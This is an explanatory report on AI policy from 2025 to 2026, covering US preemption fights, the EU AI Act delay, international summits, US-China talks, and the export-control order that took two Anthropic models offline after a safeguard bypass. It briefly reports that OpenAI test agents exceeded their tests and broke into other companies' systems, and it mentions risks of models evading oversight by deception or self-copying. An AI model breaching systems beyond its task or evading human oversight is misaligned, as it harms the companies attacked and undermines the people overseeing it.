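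States still enacted 280 AI-related laws in 2026, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures, cited in *AI Regulation in 2026* (Niparko, 2026). New York and Illinois completed their frontier safety laws that year despite the threat of lawsuits.

Congress, meanwhile, moved toward a bargain like the one Obernolte had described before the moratorium. Tech Times' *Federal AI Preemption Talks* (2026) reported that the White House proposed a "minimally burdensome national standard" in March 2026, and that by June its negotiators were discussing limits on state AI laws in exchange for support on children's online safety. Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan then sponsored the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from adding new duties for developers on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. In November Trahan described a version with "floor preemption",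 which would override only state laws weaker than the federal standard, nearly the opposite of what Guthrie had put into the budget bill.

The Justice Department also broadened its priorities. In November 2026 it formed another task force, this one to coordinate criminal and civil cases over the misuse of AI, according to Dille (2026) in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*.

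### A correction or a retreat

Supporters of the 2025 policies thought governments had overreacted to ChatGPT. Thierer counted more than 700 federal and state AI proposals by May 2024 and argued that laws on deceptive practices, civil rights and defective products already covered the likely harms. R Street Institute's *Love it or hate it, the AI moratorium will be back* quotes his warning that the moratorium's defeat would hobble the country's ability to compete. Polis's doubts about a law he had signed make the supporters' view somewhat more credible, because he had no partisan reason to help Trump.

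The case against regulation is weaker on particulars. Trump called Biden's order an "attempt to paralyze this industry", but the main thing it required of developers was to file reports. Supporters of the moratorium also complained that state laws conflicted. When Obsolete's reporter asked them for two laws that a company could not obey at once, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a libertarian think tank, pointed to 57 different definitions of AI. Differing definitions make compliance harder, but they aren't an example of two laws that conflict.

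Abiri makes the fullest case that this was a retreat. He argues that governments are giving up safety oversight because they believe that developing AI faster will make their countries safer. That belief holds only if a technological lead lasts, regulation slows innovation substantially, and winning the race improves security. He counters that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months, that clear rules can encourage investment, and that unregulated models could help anyone build biological weapons.

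His last point is the strongest, since a dangerous capability that spreads quickly also threatens the country that developed it. The narrowing gap is more ambiguous, because a government that wants to stay ahead could conclude that its lead is too small to risk any delay. Much of the research on whether regulation slows innovation concerns environmental rules, as Abiri acknowledges, so how far it applies to AI is uncertain. China is a more direct test. Obsolete points out that China regulates AI much more strictly than the United States does, yet has quickly narrowed the American lead, reportedly from years to months.

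## The European AI Act and the international summits

The European Union's binding AI Act became law in August 2024 and was taking effect while Republicans in Washington were trying to override state AI laws. Congress had passed nothing like it. Countries may therefore have separate Overton windows, as Marsh thought the two American parties did, and a rule that is ordinary in Brussels could be unthinkable in Washington. Governments have also met at a series of AI summits since 2023, where they had to write statements that all of them would sign. Those statements give a rough idea of where their windows overlapped.

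### The 2021 proposal

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in April 2021, when American and British officials were still relying on guidance. The proposal sorted uses of AI into four groups by risk.

- A few uses would be illegal, such as "social scoring", in which a government rates people by their behavior and treats them worse for a low score.
- High-risk uses, such as software that sifts job applicants or a safety component in a medical device, would be legal if the developer managed the risks, kept records, provided for human oversight and showed before selling the system that it met the requirements.
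- Companies that offered chatbots or deepfake tools would have to make sure people knew they were dealing with AI.
- Everything else, such as spam filters, would carry no new duties.

The high-risk rules belong at step 4 on the scale of positions, mandatory testing with power to block a model, because national authorities can order products that violate the rules off the market. But they are a mild version of step 4, since most developers of high-risk software, including those who make hiring tools, check their own systems. The Commission also regulated products according to their purpose, much as British ministers later preferred to do, rather than the capability of the underlying model. Its draft had no rules for general-purpose models.

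### Rules for general-purpose models

In 2022, before ChatGPT came out, France proposed adding rules on general-purpose AI to the Act. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) recounts that by late 2023 France had joined Germany and Italy in opposing such rules. The three governments wanted companies to regulate themselves, so that Europe could compete in "the global race of AI". In the meantime, the French start-up Mistral had raised 105 million euros to build general-purpose models. One of its co-founders, Cédric O, had been President Emmanuel Macron's minister for digital affairs, and he warned that heavy compliance costs in the Act "could kill Mistral".

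Negotiators for the EU's governments and the European Parliament settled the matter in December 2023 by keeping binding rules but reserving the strict ones for the largest models. Every developer of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation, publish a summary of its training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. A developer whose model poses "systemic risk" must also test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's 2023 order. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can add smaller models that it considers just as capable.

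In the preamble to the Act, the lawmakers mention dangers beyond biased software, including help with chemical and biological weapons, and models that escape human control or copy themselves. The Commission can fine a developer and order it to restrict or withdraw a model. The Act does not require the advance licensing that Sam Altman had suggested to the US Senate, but the Commission's power to order a model's withdrawal puts the Act at step 4 for frontier models too.

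The Parliament approved the Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, and it became law that August. Less than two months later, Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, although that bill would have applied only to models ten times larger. The difference probably has a lot to do with where the AI companies are. Most of the leading ones were in California, while almost all those the EU's strict rules would cover were foreign. France also fits this explanation, because it turned against the rules once it had a promising developer of its own.

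### From refusing a delay to granting one

The Act's duties were to begin in stages: bans in February 2025, rules for general-purpose models in August 2025, most high-risk rules in August 2026, and rules for AI inside regulated products in August 2027. Pressure for a delay grew before most of them began. The Swedish prime minister called for a pause in the rollout in the first half of 2025, and in early July the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year postponement. On July 4 a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters that there would be no stopping the clock, no grace period and no pause. The rules for general-purpose models began to apply on August 2.

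On November 19, four and a half months after that refusal, the Commission proposed a delay as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The official reason was that the detailed technical standards companies had to meet for their high-risk systems were not ready. According to the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), this and slow preparations by national governments had produced a compliance burden "heavier than expected". That is a fair complaint, but the standards were already running late in July, so lateness alone doesn't explain why the Commission changed its mind. The Council, which represents the member governments, also had economic reasons. It presented the final law as a step toward "a more competitive European Union" in a press release titled *Artificial Intelligence* on the website of the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS.

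The Commission had wanted the new start date to depend on when the standards were ready, with a final deadline in case they never were. Lawmakers chose fixed dates instead. The Parliament passed the package on June 16, 2026, by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. It took effect on July 27, six days before the main high-risk rules would have applied. The law firm Cooley sets out the old and new dates:

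| Rules | Date before the Omnibus | Date after it |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring, education and policing | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products such as toys and medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 |
| At least one official test environment ("sandbox") in every member state | August 2, 2026 | August 2, 2027 |
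| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child abuse images | None | December 2, 2026 |

The EU therefore retreated on everyday uses of AI but held firm on the most powerful models. It also added the ban on sexual images after a scandal over Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Lawmakers refused the Commission's request to stop registering systems that developers had judged not to be high-risk, but they simplified the procedure. They loosened other duties, however. For instance, companies no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI and must only take measures to support that understanding.

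The EU's postponement is much milder than what Republicans attempted in the United States in 2025. Guthrie and Cruz wanted to stop states from enforcing their AI laws and had no replacement for them, whereas the EU delayed part of a law that remains in force. If the Commission asks for another delay in 2027, it will start to look as if European politicians no longer want to defend the high-risk rules.

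### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

The British government held the first AI summit at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2, 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration along with the EU. They agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether intended or not. They were particularly worried about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation, and mentioned that it is difficult to keep models in line with human intent. They promised to cooperate on research and hold more summits, but left each country to choose its own policies.

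Ministers went into more detail at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Twenty-seven countries and the EU agreed that a model could pose severe risks if it gave meaningful help to people trying to make chemical or biological weapons, or if it escaped human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. China did not sign this statement. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, promised to decide in advance what level of risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. This amounts to a conditional halt to development, which no government had yet put into law, but it is still step 2, voluntary guidance, because each company chose its own limit and nobody could enforce it.

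At the Paris summit in February 2025, President Macron's government shifted the focus from AI's dangers to its opportunities. Companies and investors announced more than 100 billion euros of AI investment. About 60 countries, again including China, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. They commended the earlier summits for their work on safety but did not repeat the warning of catastrophic harm. They promised instead to keep working on AI's threat to the integrity of information.

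Vice President JD Vance told the summit that restricting AI would mean "paralyzing one of the most promising technologies we have seen in generations", and dismissed "hand-wringing about safety". He criticized the EU's laws on data protection and online platforms, asked for international rules that would help AI grow, and demanded AI free of "ideological bias". Kraus explains that some Republicans believe "AI safety" is often a polite name for left-wing social policy.

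The United States and Britain both refused to sign the Paris statement, apparently for different reasons. The Trump administration disliked the whole approach. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with hard questions of national security. If that was the real reason, Britain refused partly because the text was too weak, though Keir Starmer's government may also have wanted to stay close to Washington. The same week, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The Trump administration later dropped "safety" from the American institute's name too and told it to guard against "burdensome" foreign regulation.

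India hosted the next summit in New Delhi in February 2026. More than 80 countries endorsed its declaration, including China and, this time, the United States and Britain. They called for "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI, relied on voluntary measures to achieve it, and did not repeat Bletchley's language about catastrophe. Michael Kratsios, now Trump's science adviser, told the summit that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI. Roughly three times as many countries endorsed the New Delhi text as had endorsed Bletchley's, partly because the hosts had invited more of them and partly because the text contained less to object to.

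Declarations like these are weaker evidence about the Overton window than a vote on a bill. Hardly any voters read them, so a leader can sign one without risking reelection, and a single reluctant government can weaken the wording. But diplomats fight over that wording, so it matters that the United States joined China in signing a warning of catastrophe in 2023 but would not sign a much milder text in 2025.

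### The G7 and the G20

The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, made a similar shift. In 2023 its members wrote a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, which included testing for biological threats and for models that could replicate themselves. At their 2025 summit in Canada they issued a *Statement on AI for Prosperity* that, as Kraus points out, does not contain the word "safety". The leaders also left out deepfake fraud and biological threats. The dangers they did mention were the strain on power grids and the risk that people would miss out on the technology.

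The Trump administration then took its case to the G20, which also includes China, Russia and most of the largest developing economies. On September 2, 2026, ministers meeting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, unanimously backed a non-binding American text called the Carolina Principles. Governments that follow it would avoid creating new AI regulators and consider the drawbacks of delaying useful products, according to Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*. MeriTalk's *G20 Members Back Light-Touch Approach to AI Regulation* quotes the text as saying they would rely on "existing sector-specific regulatory approaches", with new rules only for problems that the old ones cannot handle. The principles are close to the memo that Trump's budget office sent to American agencies in 2020. Kratsios, who had defended the draft of that memo, helped present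 the new text.

The unanimous vote suggests more agreement than there was. The EU is a G20 member and already had a new regulator, the AI Office, which it is unlikely to have read the principles as telling it to close. The phrase "where appropriate" also left every government room to make exceptions. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice president for technology, told the meeting that AI was creating new threats, mentioned a recent wave of attacks by models that nobody was controlling, and asked for close international coordination, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom's *Συναίνεση του G20 σε αμερικανικό πλαίσιο για πιο ευέλικτους κανόνες ΤΝ* (2026). Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also told the meeting that international standards and oversight were needed. Jensen Huang of Nvidia wanted governments to regulate "practical and actual harm" and leave hypothetical dangers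 to the companies.

### Britain's warning in November 2026

Labour, which won the British election of July 2024, had promised binding rules for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". A year later ministers had published neither a bill nor a consultation, according to City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK's broken AI policy*. In December 2025 a party member complained about this in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*. The member asked the government, which was still at step 2, to move to step 7 by making the pursuit of superintelligence illegal and negotiating an international ban.

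Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and at first treated AI as a side issue. On November 27 hackers attacked the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits, forcing some of its online services offline. Two days later the AI Security Institute sent Burnham a letter, and on November 30 he read parts of it to a committee of senior members of Parliament. The institute had written that companies were using AI to build their next models, and that AI might come to build more capable successors with little or no human involvement, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. It believed, though it was "highly uncertain", that AI's abilities could grow faster than anyone's ability to oversee them. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause 'significant harm' without new rules* also reported his claim that the national cybersecurity agency had received more reports of AI-assisted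 attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

Burnham told the committee that the world was at a "tipping point" and called for an urgent international agreement on four guardrails. Under these, people would be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers would be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts would be able to check how developers manage those risks, and governments would keep AI out of the hands of people who would misuse it. He plans to turn the guardrails into a "Manchester Compact" when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027, and will lead a new cabinet committee on AI, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

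The prime minister's warning was closer to Bletchley than to anything a British government had said since, but the remedies he proposed were modest. Openness and incident reports belong to step 3 (duties to disclose), and outside checks come close to step 4. He did not ask for a pause or a slower pace. At home he asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with testing, so British policy remains voluntary for now. Dario Amodei of Anthropic endorsed the statement the same day and said the principle of human control "needs real mechanisms behind it", according to Vanguard's *World at AI 'tipping point', UK PM warns* (2026).

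The timing suggests that the cyberattack and the letter influenced Burnham more than party politics did. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes one commentator who thinks it took both to get him "truly exercised". But a government that has just lost some of its own services to an attack has good reason to talk tough, so a better test of his commitment will be whether he introduces the bill that Labour promised in 2024.

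### What Trump and Xi have agreed

Chinese leaders say they want AI to develop quickly and stay under human control. Xi Jinping repeated this in Washington in September 2026, saying that both countries had the "capability and responsibility" to manage AI for good, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. He did not ask for AI to slow down. China has also been building its own alliances, signing AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly poorer ones, at a Shanghai conference in July (Asia Times, 2026). Chinese officials suspect that American talk of safety hides a wish for control. Just before the Chapel Hill meeting, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster accused the United States of using safety limits as a cover for control and singled out Anthropic for keeping its best models from Chinese users.

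Biden and Xi had already agreed in 2024 to keep humans in charge of decisions about nuclear weapons, and their officials had met in Geneva to talk about AI. Under Trump the contacts lapsed and then resumed in three steps:

1. In May 2026, during Trump's visit to China, the two presidents agreed that their governments would hold a formal dialogue on AI, Beijing confirmed (South China Morning Post (2026)).
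2. In September, in Washington, they agreed on a regular dialogue about risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to the White House fact sheet in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).
3. On November 19, in Shenzhen, they agreed that humans should take part in any military decision that uses AI, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Trump announced the next day that there would also be "joint guardrails".

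The September agreement is the firmest of these, because both governments described it in writing. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from Shenzhen mentions the military understanding. Trump gave no details of the guardrails. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", Trump's current name for all AI, so an agreement on SI is unrelated to the superintelligence that campaigners want to ban. China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording.

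Trump's own position moved less than the word "guardrails" suggests. Before the September summit he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and claimed that China felt the same. In Shenzhen he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". The day after he met Xi there, he told reporters at the White House, "Problem is, it may be too super", as KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported. In September, Roytburg (2026) had already noted in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Trump was rejecting in public what his officials were discussing. Some members of Congress want a treaty, which the talks have not produced, and the administration tightened limits on chip sales to China in the week of the Shenzhen meeting. But Trump can now talk about joint limits with China without seeming to betray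 his supporters, which would have been hard to imagine when Vance spoke in Paris.

### Separate windows under the same pressure

Governments were never at the same point on the scale, and their laws are evidence of several Overton windows rather than one. In the summer of 2025 the White House was at step 1, Britain was at step 2 and the EU was at step 4, and politicians in each place faced no obvious electoral danger for their position.

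In 2025 the EU, Britain, the G7 and NATO all put more emphasis on adopting AI and less on its dangers, while Japan and South Korea passed laws friendlier to industry than the AI Act. Kraus attributes much of this shift to Trump, whose officials lobbied against the AI Act while he threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules hurt American firms. Allies already arguing with him about trade and defense had little wish to add another dispute. But France had turned against strict rules a year before his election, and had also begun planning a summit about opportunity before he won. Fear of falling behind, and lobbying by companies that profited from that fear, explain the early movement better. Trump's return then made the shift much harder to resist.

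A minister who thinks AI is dangerous may still oppose a strict national law for fear that companies will move to a more lenient country, yet support the same rule in a treaty. Burnham's choice of an international compact over a British bill fits this reasoning, although a government that wanted to postpone a fight with the industry would do the same.

G20 leaders are due to meet in Florida in mid-December 2026, where Trump wants them to formally adopt the Carolina Principles. British ministers backed those principles in September, and the AI Security Institute plans to publish its proposals for new international standards before the meeting.

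## The order that took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026

The Trump administration spent much of 2026 urging other governments to regulate AI lightly. But in June it forced Anthropic, an American company, to switch off its two most capable models three days after their release. Officials used export law, without going to Congress, and acted about a day after first hearing of the problem. The models stayed offline for 18 days.

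### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They share an underlying model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, which helps both people who repair computer systems and people who attack them. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted organizations for defensive work. Fable 5 was available to everyone and passed risky requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

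Officials already distrusted Anthropic. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), the administration had approved a list of 111 organizations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic later added about 50 more. The Washington Post reported that the additions included a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China, and that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. An older dispute dated from February, when Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models because the company would not let the military use them for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and Anthropic challenged the label in court.

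On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials that his researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors. Jassy then spoke to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and, according to Herrera and Nolan's sources, stressed that he was worried about every leading company's models. On Friday senior officials met and then held three calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) reports that they urged him to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. He replied that the bypass was narrow and much less serious than one that would defeat the safeguards in general.

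The two sides describe that day differently. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a senior White House official who called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". A source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the company had no earlier sign that the government considered Fable a security threat, and that the Commerce Department gave it 90 minutes to act.

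The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. From then on the company needed a license before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if it did not comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone. Amodei had called Lutnick back that evening after realizing that the models would have to come down for everyone, and Lutnick told him that this was the goal, according to a US official in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

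### How access came back

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington that weekend. The NSA and the Commerce Department's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, decided that the company's first changes were not good enough. On June 26 Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to return for a list of approved organizations and for Anthropic's foreign staff, but kept the controls on Fable 5. He withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, and the public could use Fable 5 again on July 1.

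By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, according to its post *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The filter also blocked programmers' harmless requests more often. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks in its models, to tell the government about malicious activity, and to work with it on standards and releases for Mythos, Fable and future models. Anthropic itself made more specific promises to give government testers early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research.

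Lutnick kept the right to bring the controls back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, points out that he set no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal. The firm represented a customer that sued over the order, but its description of the terms is fair. Anthropic got its models back conditionally, and no other developer learned what it would have to do to avoid the same treatment.

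### The law behind the order

Export controls require companies to get a government license before sending certain goods, software or technical information abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs most of them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under its "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. BIS can also impose a license requirement on a company by privately sending it an "is informed" letter. The requirement takes effect immediately, without a published rule or a public comment period. BIS had regularly used such letters to block sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

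Lutnick cited two powers. The Act lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. BIS's regulations let it require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. But he applied the license requirement to every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called "without precedent".

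A bigger difficulty is whether letting someone use a model counts as an export. The user sends a question over the internet and gets an answer, while the model's weights stay on Anthropic's servers. BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

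The government's best reply is that access to a model gives away some of its technology, because a rival can ask it an enormous number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a practice called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* counters that an engineer can laboriously work backward from a finished program to its source code, yet the rules on deemed exports don't cover finished programs. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was more sympathetic to the government. He thought some of a model's answers might count as controlled technical information if they helped someone carry out a cyberattack. But that would justify controlling the dangerous answers, and would justify banning all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters didn't work, which was the point in dispute.

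The administration published neither the order nor its reasons. Lutnick's letter became public only because Bloomberg printed it on June 16, and he did not explain in it why the restrictions were necessary. Two days later, Sam Liccardo and three other House members, two of them Republicans, sent him twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked what evidence he had, whether other companies' models had the same ability, and what would persuade him to restore access. One of the Republicans, Jay Obernolte, had defended the ten-year ban on state AI laws a year earlier.

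Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, gave a partial answer at a House hearing in July (S&P Global, 2026). He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk, and that "is informed" letters don't need the review by other departments that license applications get. No judge has ruled on any of this. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 but dropped the case once the models returned.

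### Whether it was a pause

Elmore, the pause campaigner, counted the order as a partial pause because Anthropic was the leading AI company and these were its most advanced models. One official's explanation also sounds like a pause. The official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defenses, which might take a few weeks.

But campaigners want to stop companies from training more powerful models, and Lutnick did not restrict training. Anthropic could have started work on a successor immediately, and its competitors carried on as before. The ban on foreign employees might have slowed Anthropic's research. According to *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), Dean Ball, who briefly served in the Trump administration and thought the order "cartoonish", speculated that some people who fear AI might welcome it for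 that reason. But after two weeks, Lutnick exempted those employees from the ban for Mythos 5.

The order fits better at step 4 on the scale, mandatory testing with power to block a model, except that officials blocked the models without an agreed test. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argued that the administration had created a licensing regime, but "the worst version of one", because it was arbitrary and came after release.

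Elmore also found it significant that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had shared a passage from a newspaper opinion piece with the caption "Yes". The passage argued that if the AI companies' direst warnings were true, the government should stop AI development immediately. Sincere agreement would be a remarkable change for Sacks, who had said "we've got to let the private sector cook". But he had also accused Anthropic of using fear to win favorable regulation, so he may have been mocking its warnings.

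### Whether the danger justified it

Security professionals mostly thought the order was a mistake. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former chief security officer, led an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. Fortune (2026) reported that nearly 80 people signed it over the weekend and that more than 125, including the cryptographer Bruce Schneier, had signed by June 16. The signers wrote that the models were good at finding software flaws but "not uniquely good", and that Chinese models with published weights were only months behind the best American ones. The order would therefore take a valuable tool from defenders without hindering attackers much.

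The evidence about this bypass mostly supports them. Anthropic found that every other model it tested, including some much weaker ones, could reproduce the most serious result in Amazon's report. It also said government testers had examined its old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic had a lot of money at stake in those findings. Officials told Politico they had checked Amazon's findings with the NSA and felt they had "proof", but they published none of it.

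The experts' argument also weakens the legal case. If foreign spies could get the same help from models that Lutnick left alone, withdrawing Fable 5 would hardly reduce the risk he cited. The government could have made a better argument by pointing to bypasses that nobody had found yet. On the day of the release, a researcher at Britain's AI Security Institute wrote that his team had made "substantial progress" toward a much broader bypass, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). Anthropic itself expected that someone would eventually find one. How much risk to accept in the meantime is a matter of judgment, and Anthropic had spent months warning how dangerous the underlying model was. Peter Girnus, a security researcher, remarked that if a company keeps describing its product as a munition, a government will eventually believe it.

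### Whether it was a feud

Many people suspected that the administration simply wanted to hurt Anthropic. Lutnick named two models from one company and gave no standard that could apply to other companies' models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated, writing that events kept proving the Pentagon right to have thrown the company out. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar abilities.

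OpenAI's experience two weeks later counts against that explanation. The government asked it to hold back its new GPT-5.6, and the company released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Sam Altman accepted the need for extensive safety testing but did not like the idea of the government picking his customers, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Officials made this request even though OpenAI is Anthropic's rival, so they do seem to have been worried about what such models could do. Anthropic's bad relations with the administration probably explain why it got a threat of prosecution while OpenAI got a request. The administration instead says that Anthropic had refused a polite request. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026),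 an official blamed the company's reaction to the security concern.

### A power without a policy

In May Trump had put off signing an executive order on voluntary reporting because he didn't want to threaten America's lead over China. The shorter order he signed on June 2 invited developers to let the government examine their models for up to 30 days before release, and ruled out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Ten days later his commerce secretary told Anthropic to get a license. The administration's written policy was still at step 2, voluntary guidance, but its conduct had reached step 4. Kessler told the House that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the June 2 order, which suggests that following it was not really voluntary.

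Much of the criticism concerned how the government had acted rather than whether it should be able to stop a model. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat at Kessler's hearing, complained that major decisions were being made in private letters to individual companies instead of under public rules that apply to everyone. On the night it switched the models off, even Anthropic wrote that the government "should have the ability to block unsafe deployments" under a fair process set out in law. Some critics rejected the power itself. The R Street Institute, whose scholar had proposed the moratorium on AI rules, argued that every model will have flaws that need patching and that this is not a national security crisis.

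In response to the order, Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warned that a country relying on others for its technology can be "unplugged overnight". He and Jordan Bardella, another French politician, urged Europeans to back companies such as Mistral. If other governments follow that advice, the order will have encouraged them to build more AI.

Lutnick was not up for election and Trump cannot run for a third term, so neither was risking reelection. The order mainly changed what people thought possible. In 2023 senators had dismissed a pause because, as Cory Booker said, nobody was pausing. By the summer of 2026 the US government had shown it could stop a frontier model in an evening, at least when the company was American and kept the weights on its own servers. Trump later claimed that existing powers like the one used for the order were enough, while some members of Congress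 wrote bills that would create an explicit power to shut models down.

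## AI companies call for slower development in 2026

In 2023 Sam Altman told senators that a six-month pause was the wrong way to make AI safe, and no major lab announced one. By September 2026 Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had backed a public call by Dario Amodei of Anthropic to slow down. The government had taken Anthropic's most capable models offline three months earlier. By early December Anthropic had postponed training its next model, and OpenAI had proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Company leaders were now arguing for a legally slowed pace, step 5 on the scale of positions, which senators had hardly discussed in 2023.

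### The employees' letter

On July 28, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". By the next day it had more than 1,200 signatures, some from senior executives (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The programmer Simon Willison put the total at 1,324 on his blog. Signatories included Amodei, his co-founder Jack Clark, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence.

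The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that would let people "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". By "automated" they meant the growing use of AI models to do AI research. Companies can't keep an agreement to slow down unless they can measure each other's pace and check that nobody is cheating. The signers wanted the means to slow down in case that became necessary, and left open whether it already was. This made the statement easy to sign, like the one-sentence extinction statement of 2023, but this time the signers made a specific request of a government.

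In the same month, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had gone beyond their tests and broken into other companies' systems. Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it had forced OpenAI to pause its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He later said on a podcast that the industry might have to pace development to give society time to "harden". Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who had signed the statement, compared automating AI research to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that survival depended on coordinating to slow it.

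The Axios headline refers to the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory. Every lab might prefer that they all slow down, but each keeps racing because a lab that slows alone loses customers and researchers to the others. This explains why the employees wrote to Washington even though their own chief executives could have slowed down without permission.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

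On September 8, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was resigning after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*). PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) noted that people inside and outside the industry had already raised the same concerns. Coxon's post still had more than 115 million views within about a day.

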